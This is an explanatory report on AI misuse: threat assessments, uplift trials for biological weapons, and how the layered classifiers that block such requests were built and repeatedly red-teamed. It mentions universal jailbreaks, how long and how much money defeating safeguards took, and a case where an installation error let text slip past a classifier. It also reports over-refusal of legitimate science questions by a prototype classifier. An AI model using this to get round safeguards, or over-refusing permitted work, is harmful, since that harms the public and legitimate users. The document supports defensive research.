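# Measure and Countermeasure in AI Misuse: How Threat Assessments and Safeguards Change Each Other

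## Measures, countermeasures and why a threat assessment goes out of date

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as breaking into computer networks, defrauding people, or preparing a chemical or biological weapon. Developers try to prevent it with safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop users getting harmful help from a model. Governments, developers and outside researchers also write threat assessments, which judge, as of a given date, who could do what harm with AI and how likely that harm is. These assessments go out of date quickly, often through no fault of the people who wrote them.

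Biology shows how a threat assessment can go out of date. In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, first found one that outperformed people with PhDs on its private set of biology questions. Developers came to defend biology more heavily than most other subjects. AISI's red team, which attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses, looked for jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. In every system it tested, the team found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, but doing so became harder. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives a 40-fold rise in the expert effort required between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025),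 the head of the red team, said the time required had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. Then, in February 2026, the team introduced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Anyone who had assumed that an attack would take an expert seven hours then had to reassess the threat.

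Military writers call this back-and-forth the measure-countermeasure dynamic. A measure is a new capability or method that one side gains, and a countermeasure is what the other side does to cancel or reduce its effect. Christopher Mouton and Caleb Lucas applied the idea to AI in a 2023 RAND commentary, *Taking the Measure of AI and National Security*. They called the dynamic central to the development and governance of AI, and one of its least appreciated features. They argued that policy will almost always lag behind the technology, because nobody can predict which capabilities will emerge or how politics and society will change with them.

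One proposed approach is "sequential robustness". A government that follows it acts at once on the problems it already has tools for, examines those it has no tools for, and keeps studying new threats as they emerge. It treats its present arrangements as temporary and does not wait for an ideal solution. This is sensible, but there are two difficulties. If a government acts early on thin evidence and the alarm turns out to be false, its next alarm is less credible. The approach also works best where the defender can correct a decision later, which is not always possible with AI.

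The idea is much older than AI, and in the Second World War measures and countermeasures followed each other quickly. Radar finds an aircraft by the echo of a radio pulse. Chaff, thin strips of metal cut to suit the radar's wavelength, fills the screen with false echoes. Kuehl (1992), in *The Radar Eye Blinded*, recounts that Britain and Germany both saw its promise early, and that Germany stopped its own work for fear of what might happen if the British learned of it. The Royal Air Force first dropped chaff in July 1943, during the attacks on Hamburg, and took the defenders completely by surprise. Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, describes what followed. German engineers gave their main gun-control radar a second frequency band to escape jamming, and a practised crew could retune within a band in under a minute. However, a separate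 modification against chaff then needed slow readjustment after every change of frequency. American headquarters sent its bomber units a new chart of German frequencies each week. German night fighters moved to a new radar that was immune to the chaff then in use, and Allied intelligence missed it for several months. The Americans had by then shipped to England a ground jammer of more than 170 tons, built against the older night-fighter radar. That radar was almost out of service before the jammer was ready, and Price found no evidence in surviving German records that the jammer had any effect.

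The weekly frequency chart is the nearest thing in this story to a threat assessment: useful, dated, and certain to expire. The parallel with AI is looser in another respect. Over Germany two organised sides faced each other, the Allied air forces and the Luftwaffe, whereas an AI developer faces anybody who can open an account. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, point out that people with no harmful purpose may find and share a jailbreak which somebody else then uses. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.)

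### Actors, uplift and safeguards

An assessment has to begin with a threat actor, a person or group that uses or tries to use AI to cause harm, because the same model helps some people much more than others. Carter Musheno uses a ladder to explain this in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Each actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or staff, and a model may supply some of the missing ones. For example, a model's explanation of uranium enrichment may help a state that has centrifuges much more than a novice who has none.

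Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools they already had. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off, and a high score does not necessarily mean that the model provides uplift. A model may answer a hard chemistry question correctly but provide no uplift to a chemist, or to anyone who could have found the answer in a textbook. To establish uplift, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who do not.

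Developers can add safeguards at several points. Before training, they can filter dangerous material out of the data, which is one of five current practices that Isabella Duan and colleagues survey in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests. They can add a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests, answers or both, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Identity checks and account bans make it harder to keep trying. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also includes maintenance, meaning measures that keep the other safeguards effective over time. In the hypothetical system that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer pays for reports of new jailbreaks and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours.

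Much of this depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can leave the classifier out. Davies reported that open-weight systems were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

### Four numbers, any of which can change

A simplified version of the risk model in Clymer and colleagues multiplies four quantities:

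expected harm = number of attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of success with the help obtained × damage

Expected harm here is an average over many possible years, not a forecast for any one of them. Suppose that 200 people a year try to use a model for a certain crime. One in twenty gets past the safeguards, one in a hundred of those succeeds, and each success does $100 million of damage. The expected harm is 200 × 0.05 × 0.01 × $100 million, or $10 million a year. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

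| What changes | Attempts a year | Get past safeguards | Succeed with the help | Damage per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original assessment) | 200 | 5% | 1% | $100 million | $10 million |
| A new model | 200 | 5% | 4% | $100 million | $40 million |
| A new jailbreak | 200 | 60% | 1% | $100 million | $120 million |
| A new kind of user | 1,000 | 5% | 1% | $100 million | $50 million |
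| All three together | 1,000 | 60% | 4% | $100 million | $2.4 billion |
| Better-protected targets | 200 | 5% | 1% | $50 million | $5 million |

A new model makes the old capability evaluation wrong. The safeguards may be as strong as before, but people who get past them now receive better help. A new jailbreak leaves the capability evaluation accurate but makes the red team's estimate of how many people get through out of date. When a new kind of user appears, both tests are still accurate, but the assumption about who would try is wrong. For example, the assessors may have counted only lone amateurs, and organised fraud groups have since started using the system. In practice, such groups would also bring skills and money, which would raise other estimates in the assessment.

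Because the factors multiply, three changes that look manageable separately together produce a 240-fold increase. The last row shows that an old assessment can also overstate the risk. Clymer and colleagues note that society can reduce the harm from misuse without changing the model, for example by hardening critical infrastructure.

The chance of getting past the safeguards is the least satisfactory of the four numbers, because it depends on how long people keep trying. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of success would be about 7% for one attempt and about 97% for fifty. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and developers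 ban accounts, but a safeguard that stops 93% of attempts may still do little against someone who keeps trying.

For this reason the full version of the model treats safeguards as a delay. Its authors write the risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the damage per success, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. Suppose that someone would need 40 days to make a certain number of useful requests to an unprotected model, and that getting those same requests past the safeguards costs another 20 days. After 60 days this person has the chance of success that they would otherwise have had after 40. Many people will have given up before then. The uplift from the protected model is R minus the risk that would exist if nobody had released the model, since some people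 would attempt the crime anyway. This explains why red teams report their results in hours or dollars: a developer can put the delay straight into the calculation.

The same paper gives some idea of how fast an assessment can fail. It simulates a universal jailbreak that removes all of a deployed system's protection at once. With its example inputs, risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, because the simulated novices need weeks or months to complete an attempt. A developer that reacts within one month would therefore be in time. A month would be far too slow for a harm that a user can cause in a few days, and the paper does not solve that case.

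They also call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes that news of a working jailbreak does not lead more people to try it, which looks doubtful. If the news does attract more people, a single event changes two factors in the formula. The formula is probably more useful for identifying which number is out of date than for producing a reliable total.

### What a model can do, and how hard it is to unlock

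What a model can do without safeguards is a separate question from how hard the safeguards are to defeat. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) defines "raw capability potential" as what a system can do regardless of any protection around it, and lists safeguards as a separate element. The two are easy to confuse. A tester who sees a model refuse may conclude that it cannot help, when one new jailbreak would show that it can. The opposite mistake is to treat every successful jailbreak as a disaster. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That result is evidence about the safeguards, but it would take a different test to find out whether the tips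 would have enabled a novice to break into anything. AISI itself warns that a model's compliance does not show that its answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

So far, a model's capability is only weakly connected to its resistance to jailbreaks, though one might expect more capable models to be better at recognising harmful requests. Davies compared models' scores on capability benchmarks with their resistance to jailbreaks and found an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. He attributes the gains in resistance to engineering effort and investment. Resistance also varies by subject, so a single figure for how safe a model is would hide these differences. Davies reported in his talk that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

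The capability side of a threat assessment can also go out of date before the next model comes out. Evaluators usually cap how much computing an AI agent may use on a task, and the AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the cap changes both the capability they record and the apparent speed of progress. Outsiders can also build new agent frameworks, software that lets a model carry out tasks step by step. The institute noted in October 2024 that a new framework may bring out abilities that earlier tests of the same model had missed.

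An assessment of one company's product also depends on what other companies offer. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for far less. An attacker who needs help from a model, and does not care which, will use the cheapest one that is good enough. An assessment of a single well-defended product can therefore go out of date on the day a competitor releases one that is easier to jailbreak. A capable open-weight release may have the same effect by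 ending the adaptation buffer, which is the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious users gaining cheap access to it.

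## Studies of AI help with biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use substitute tasks to study whether AI would help. They ask participants to write a plan, answer difficult biology questions, or do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. To estimate uplift, they give some participants a model and internet access, and the rest only internet access. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that performance on substitute tasks does not always predict what people would do in the real world. Much of the disagreement about the evidence since 2023 concerns which of these tasks to trust.

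### Early studies

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past trials, the earliest of which is a classroom exercise from 2023. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) About three groups questioned chatbots and obtained relevant information, but the exercise had no control group, so it couldn't show whether a search engine would have done as well.

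In January 2024 Mouton and Lucas, with their RAND colleague Ella Guest, published a red-team study in which 15 teams planned a biological attack. Some teams used only the internet, while others also used one of two language models, and graders scored how viable the plans were. Compared with the internet-only teams, those with one model did slightly worse and those with the other did slightly better. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced gaps at least this large about two times in three. The models had their safeguards on and refused some requests, so the study tested the public products of the time, not everything the underlying models could do.

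A larger OpenAI study from the same month recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and compared people who had GPT-4 with people who had only the internet. Some participants used a research version of the model with fewer restrictions. With the model, experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and students' answers 0.25 points higher, but these differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Anthropic's 2024 trial of its Claude 3 model, with 30 experts in three groups, also found no significant uplift.

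These results describe models that are now several generations old, and even at the time they could not rule out a modest effect. If the gain for the experts in OpenAI's study was real, it suggested that people who already knew some biology would benefit first.

### Larger effects on paper

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. Most of its biology results come from capability evaluations, in which the model works alone. In 2024, models overtook people with PhDs on a private biology test of more than 280 open-ended questions. The human baseline was 38%, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts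 on troubleshooting questions that included photographs like those a novice might take in the lab.

The institute also tested people, and found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) compared with a group that had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An odds ratio of 4.7 means a smaller increase in the success rate. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be one to four, and 4.7 times those odds would be a success rate of 54%, rather than the 94% obtained by multiplying the rate itself by 4.7.

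In the institute's internal studies, novices with a model also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The institute gave no figures for a comparison group, and the heavier users may just have been more persistent, so this is weak evidence of uplift.

By then Anthropic had acted on much weaker evidence. An eight-person laboratory pilot had shown no uplift, but Anthropic's planning trials had. In the trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the control group had basic internet resources, the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times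 as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include measures to stop a model from helping with certain weapons-related tasks. Anthropic described this as a precaution. It had not shown that Opus 4 would enable anyone to build a weapon, but it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical education build one. Weak or ambiguous results, which had been a reason to carry on as usual, became a reason to add safeguards. I think this rule is more defensible when trials are this small, although it means that a developer may burden legitimate biologists because of a danger that turns out not to exist.

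### Two trials of the same generation of models

Two studies from February 2026 make the best comparison, because both gave novices the leading models of mid-2025 and they reached very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of written and computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The work came from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked under one condition. Novices with the models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight sets, and the assisted novices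 beat them on three, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question on the multiple-choice sets. Safeguards made little difference, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which the nonprofit Active Site tested 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory. They attended 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 and worked alone on five harmless tasks, three of which together represented the core of making a virus. They were trained only in safety and some general use of AI. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had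 produced them.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant in the full sample. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, at which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

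| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Write a laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Future of Life Institute, on Anthropic's trial | Groups of 8 to 10 | Draft an acquisition plan | 2.53 times the score with Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Solve written and computer problems | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |
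| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Complete three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the completion rate (0.24 to 2.62) |

### Why a written test and a laboratory trial can disagree

A written test requires only an answer, which the model can often produce without help. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some participants must have ignored good answers or made them worse. A novice who copied the models' answers would have scored well without learning any biology. In the laboratory, someone with a correct answer still has to do the work by hand.

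The internet group is also harder to outperform over eight weeks than over an afternoon, because its members have time to watch demonstrations, fail and try again. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

A step that AI does not help with can then hide a gain elsewhere. Suppose that 70% of the internet group and 90% of the AI group eventually work out a correct plan, and that one in ten people in either group has the manual skill to carry it out. The completion rates would be 7% and 9%. With about 76 people in each group, that is five successes against seven, which no statistical test could tell apart from chance. (These numbers are invented.)

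Another explanation for part of the gap is that the models gave bad advice. Experts write benchmark questions using the right technical terms, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the Active Site transcripts and notebooks. They looked at one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before starting the manual work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. But many had requested several options at once, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. By that count, up to 41% of those who started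 the manual stage correctly succeeded, rather than 21%.

The 29 may have been more careful than the other participants, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. Even so, a lack of good advice explained some of what had looked like poor hands-on skill.

### How a null result ages

Newer models give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with badly written questions. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. One of the people who ran the trial wrote a commentary on its lessons for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He or she noted that four new frontier models had launched during the trial and described the result as a snapshot of mid-2025.

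As people gain years of experience with AI tools, they may get more out of them than participants in the laboratory trial did. Those participants had four hours of training in the use of AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. But the evidence that experience helps is mixed. Within the AI group, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and participants' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth.

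Sample size was a separate problem from the start. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 300 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

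The interval in the last row of the table shows the same thing, since the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial's finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not establish that AI had no effect.

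Vaccaro and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and claim safety only if the results exclude an effect of that size. They give a fivefold increase as an example. Active Site's result excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling, which would double the expected harm in the simple risk formula of Clymer and colleagues.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). The forecasts put completion at 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. According to METR, the actual result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Anyone who did so because manual skill seemed to be the barrier had reason to reconsider when the reanalysis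 came out nine months later.

The METR commentary recommends running a new trial about every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark, but staff who can run such a trial are harder to find than the money. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a bad result, so it does not suit irreversible releases.

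Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling the gaps by predicting uplift from benchmark scores. That would work only while the scores keep rising. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are saturated, meaning that models score too high on them for the results to distinguish one model from another. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks, so a prediction that relied on easy tasks would miss those gains.

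### Whether hands-on skill is still the barrier

Sceptics hold that the main obstacles have always been practical skill and materials rather than information. The laboratory trial gives this view considerable support. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous procedure. About 94% of participants still failed to complete the core tasks. Someone acting alone and in secret would also have to obtain the equipment and materials, which no model can supply.

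In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues (2026) reply that the sceptics treat very different skills as one when they speak of tacit knowledge, or know-how that people find hard to write down. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks alone, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which large numbers of students learn every year.

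Both sides can cite the same trial. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Yet few people completed the whole sequence, and students normally have teachers. The SecureBio argument is convincing about single skills but less so about long procedures in which every step has to work. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They base this on examples of what models can explain, but the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that explanation is enough for a novice.

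If manual skill is the bottleneck, as the sceptics argue, then AI is most dangerous when used by people who already have that skill, yet nearly all the large trials have studied novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth.

### Trained biologists and the system cards of 2026

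The main evidence on trained people comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

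In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by asking biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure in 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than a control group of six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best still had two critical failures. An earlier group using Opus 4.5, an even older model, had averaged 5.6, better than the Opus 4.6 group. The groups had only about ten people each and worked under slightly different conditions, so small differences between models mean little.

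The model averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs when it worked as an agent without a biologist. As in the novice study, it was hard to tell what the human contributed. Anthropic also stressed that a significant gap would remain between even a perfect protocol and its execution.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for the previous generation, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. In the card for Mythos 5.1, published in the late summer or autumn of 2026, Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that only experts would catch.

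One exercise in that card offers evidence on whether AI can replace specialists. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored marginally higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from them, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and there was no group without AI for comparison. Still, the result suggests that a model can make up for much of what a trained biologist does not know about a neighbouring field.

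Other developers have begun to test different abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three evaluations. Two, by OpenAI, test whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments and invent computational methods. The third, by Sequitur Research, tests how much simulated laboratory work the model can carry out on its own. If models come to direct automated laboratories, a novice's lack of manual skill will matter less, and trials like Active Site's will cover a smaller part of the risk.

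The comparison group is also changing. In November 2026 the developer Reflection reported a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either its new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant, and Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models. Comparing a new model with one already available is a reasonable way to estimate what a single release adds, but if every developer does this, each release may appear to add almost nothing while the total help available keeps growing. Anthropic avoided this problem in the Mythos Preview card by measuring uplift against the tools of 2023.

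Anthropic no longer relies on showing that its models are incapable of helping with known weapons. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, and treats the model as though it does. Its conclusion that the risk is low but not negligible depends on its protections, including real-time classifiers.

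## Classifiers against biological misuse and repeated attempts to defeat them

Once a developer can no longer rule out that its model could help with a biological weapon, its case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards. Leading developers now use several at once, so a request that gets past one still has to get past the others. They rely heavily on classifiers, which red teams have spent thousands of hours attacking.

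### How the layers work

If someone asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus, it will normally decline, because its developer has trained the model to refuse such requests. This training adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but a jailbreak may still get the model to answer.

A request classifier estimates how likely a user's message is to be harmful and blocks the message if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate questions from students and scientists.

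Some requests look innocent until the model starts to answer them, so another classifier checks the answer. In Anthropic's system, it makes a new estimate after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate is too high. The user can therefore see the text as the model produces it, without waiting for a check of the whole answer.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested how much each safeguard added. They tried a random sample of prompts from a red-team exercise on different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 16% succeeded against a version with no safeguards, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding a classifier on the request reduced it to 2%, and adding a second classifier on the answer reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because the attackers had altered their questions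 so much that many of the answers were no longer harmful.

Account-level monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time. One blocked message is weak evidence of misuse, since a biology student could easily trigger a classifier by accident. Hundreds of blocked messages suggest that someone is trying to develop a jailbreak, and the developer can investigate and ban the account. Attackers usually fail many times before they succeed, which gives the developer a chance to notice them.

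Developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of new jailbreaks. A report is useful only if the developer acts on it quickly, by retraining a classifier or fixing the software around it.

### How a written list becomes a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate the training data. For chemical weapons, the permitted content includes school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals.

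A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category on the list, together with harmless and harmful answers. Another model removes any refusals. The team then creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model invent new attacks. It adds harmless text from contractors and trains the classifiers on all of it.

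Each example has one label for the complete exchange, but the answer classifier has to judge unfinished answers. The team therefore trains it to predict, from each successive portion of an answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful.

The permitted half of the list keeps the classifier from flagging every mention of chemistry. Written rules also make the system easier to update, because when a new threat appears, the team can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain without waiting to collect real attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and more varied examples all made the system harder to defeat.

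### The results of early 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to a bug bounty, and about 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400).

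Sharma and colleagues report that none of the 113 submissions answered all ten questions. When the graders required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no submission answered more than five. Many of the better submissions exploited the automatic grading, and the team thought their answers were less useful than the scores implied. One apparent success resulted from an installation error in the software around the classifier, which let participants receive a little more text after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

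However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The thousands of hours of testing are therefore evidence about a system that refused too much to be sold or to serve as a realistic safeguard.

Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content and tested them on computer-generated jailbreaks. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

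These figures cover only chemical weapons. With the broader list that includes biology, the same method produced a refusal rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic. The extra refusals also fell more heavily on people with legitimate questions about chemistry. A fixed set of prompts also doesn't change in response to a refusal, as a person's approach can.

A public challenge in February 2025 tested whether people could defeat the chemical-weapons version of the classifiers. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants then did. One used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline case of one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

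The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated persistent users and fixed weaknesses. Still, the result showed that a system that blocks 95% of prepared attacks may fail within a week against several hundred motivated people.

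### What changed in 2026

Further testing revealed a structural weakness in the original design, which used separate classifiers for requests and answers. Some exchanges are recognisably harmful only when the two are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer in the context of the request. It was harder to defeat but needed about 50% more compute.

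The team cut the cost by checking in two stages. In the final version, the initial check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model already computes while it writes. The probe costs almost nothing and screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

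Because the probe only flags exchanges for closer review, it can flag many harmless ones without annoying many users. Combining the probe's score with the classifier's also helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including their own reconstruction of the older system. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

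| Design | Added computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Number per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (older system) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (final version) | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

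The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic says the final version adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 system. This gives developers much less reason to leave the classifier off.

The final refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than that of the reconstructed older system in the table. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction because it compares the rate with the 0.38-point increase from the earlier paper. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. An average over all traffic also does not show how the system affects scientists. In separate tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

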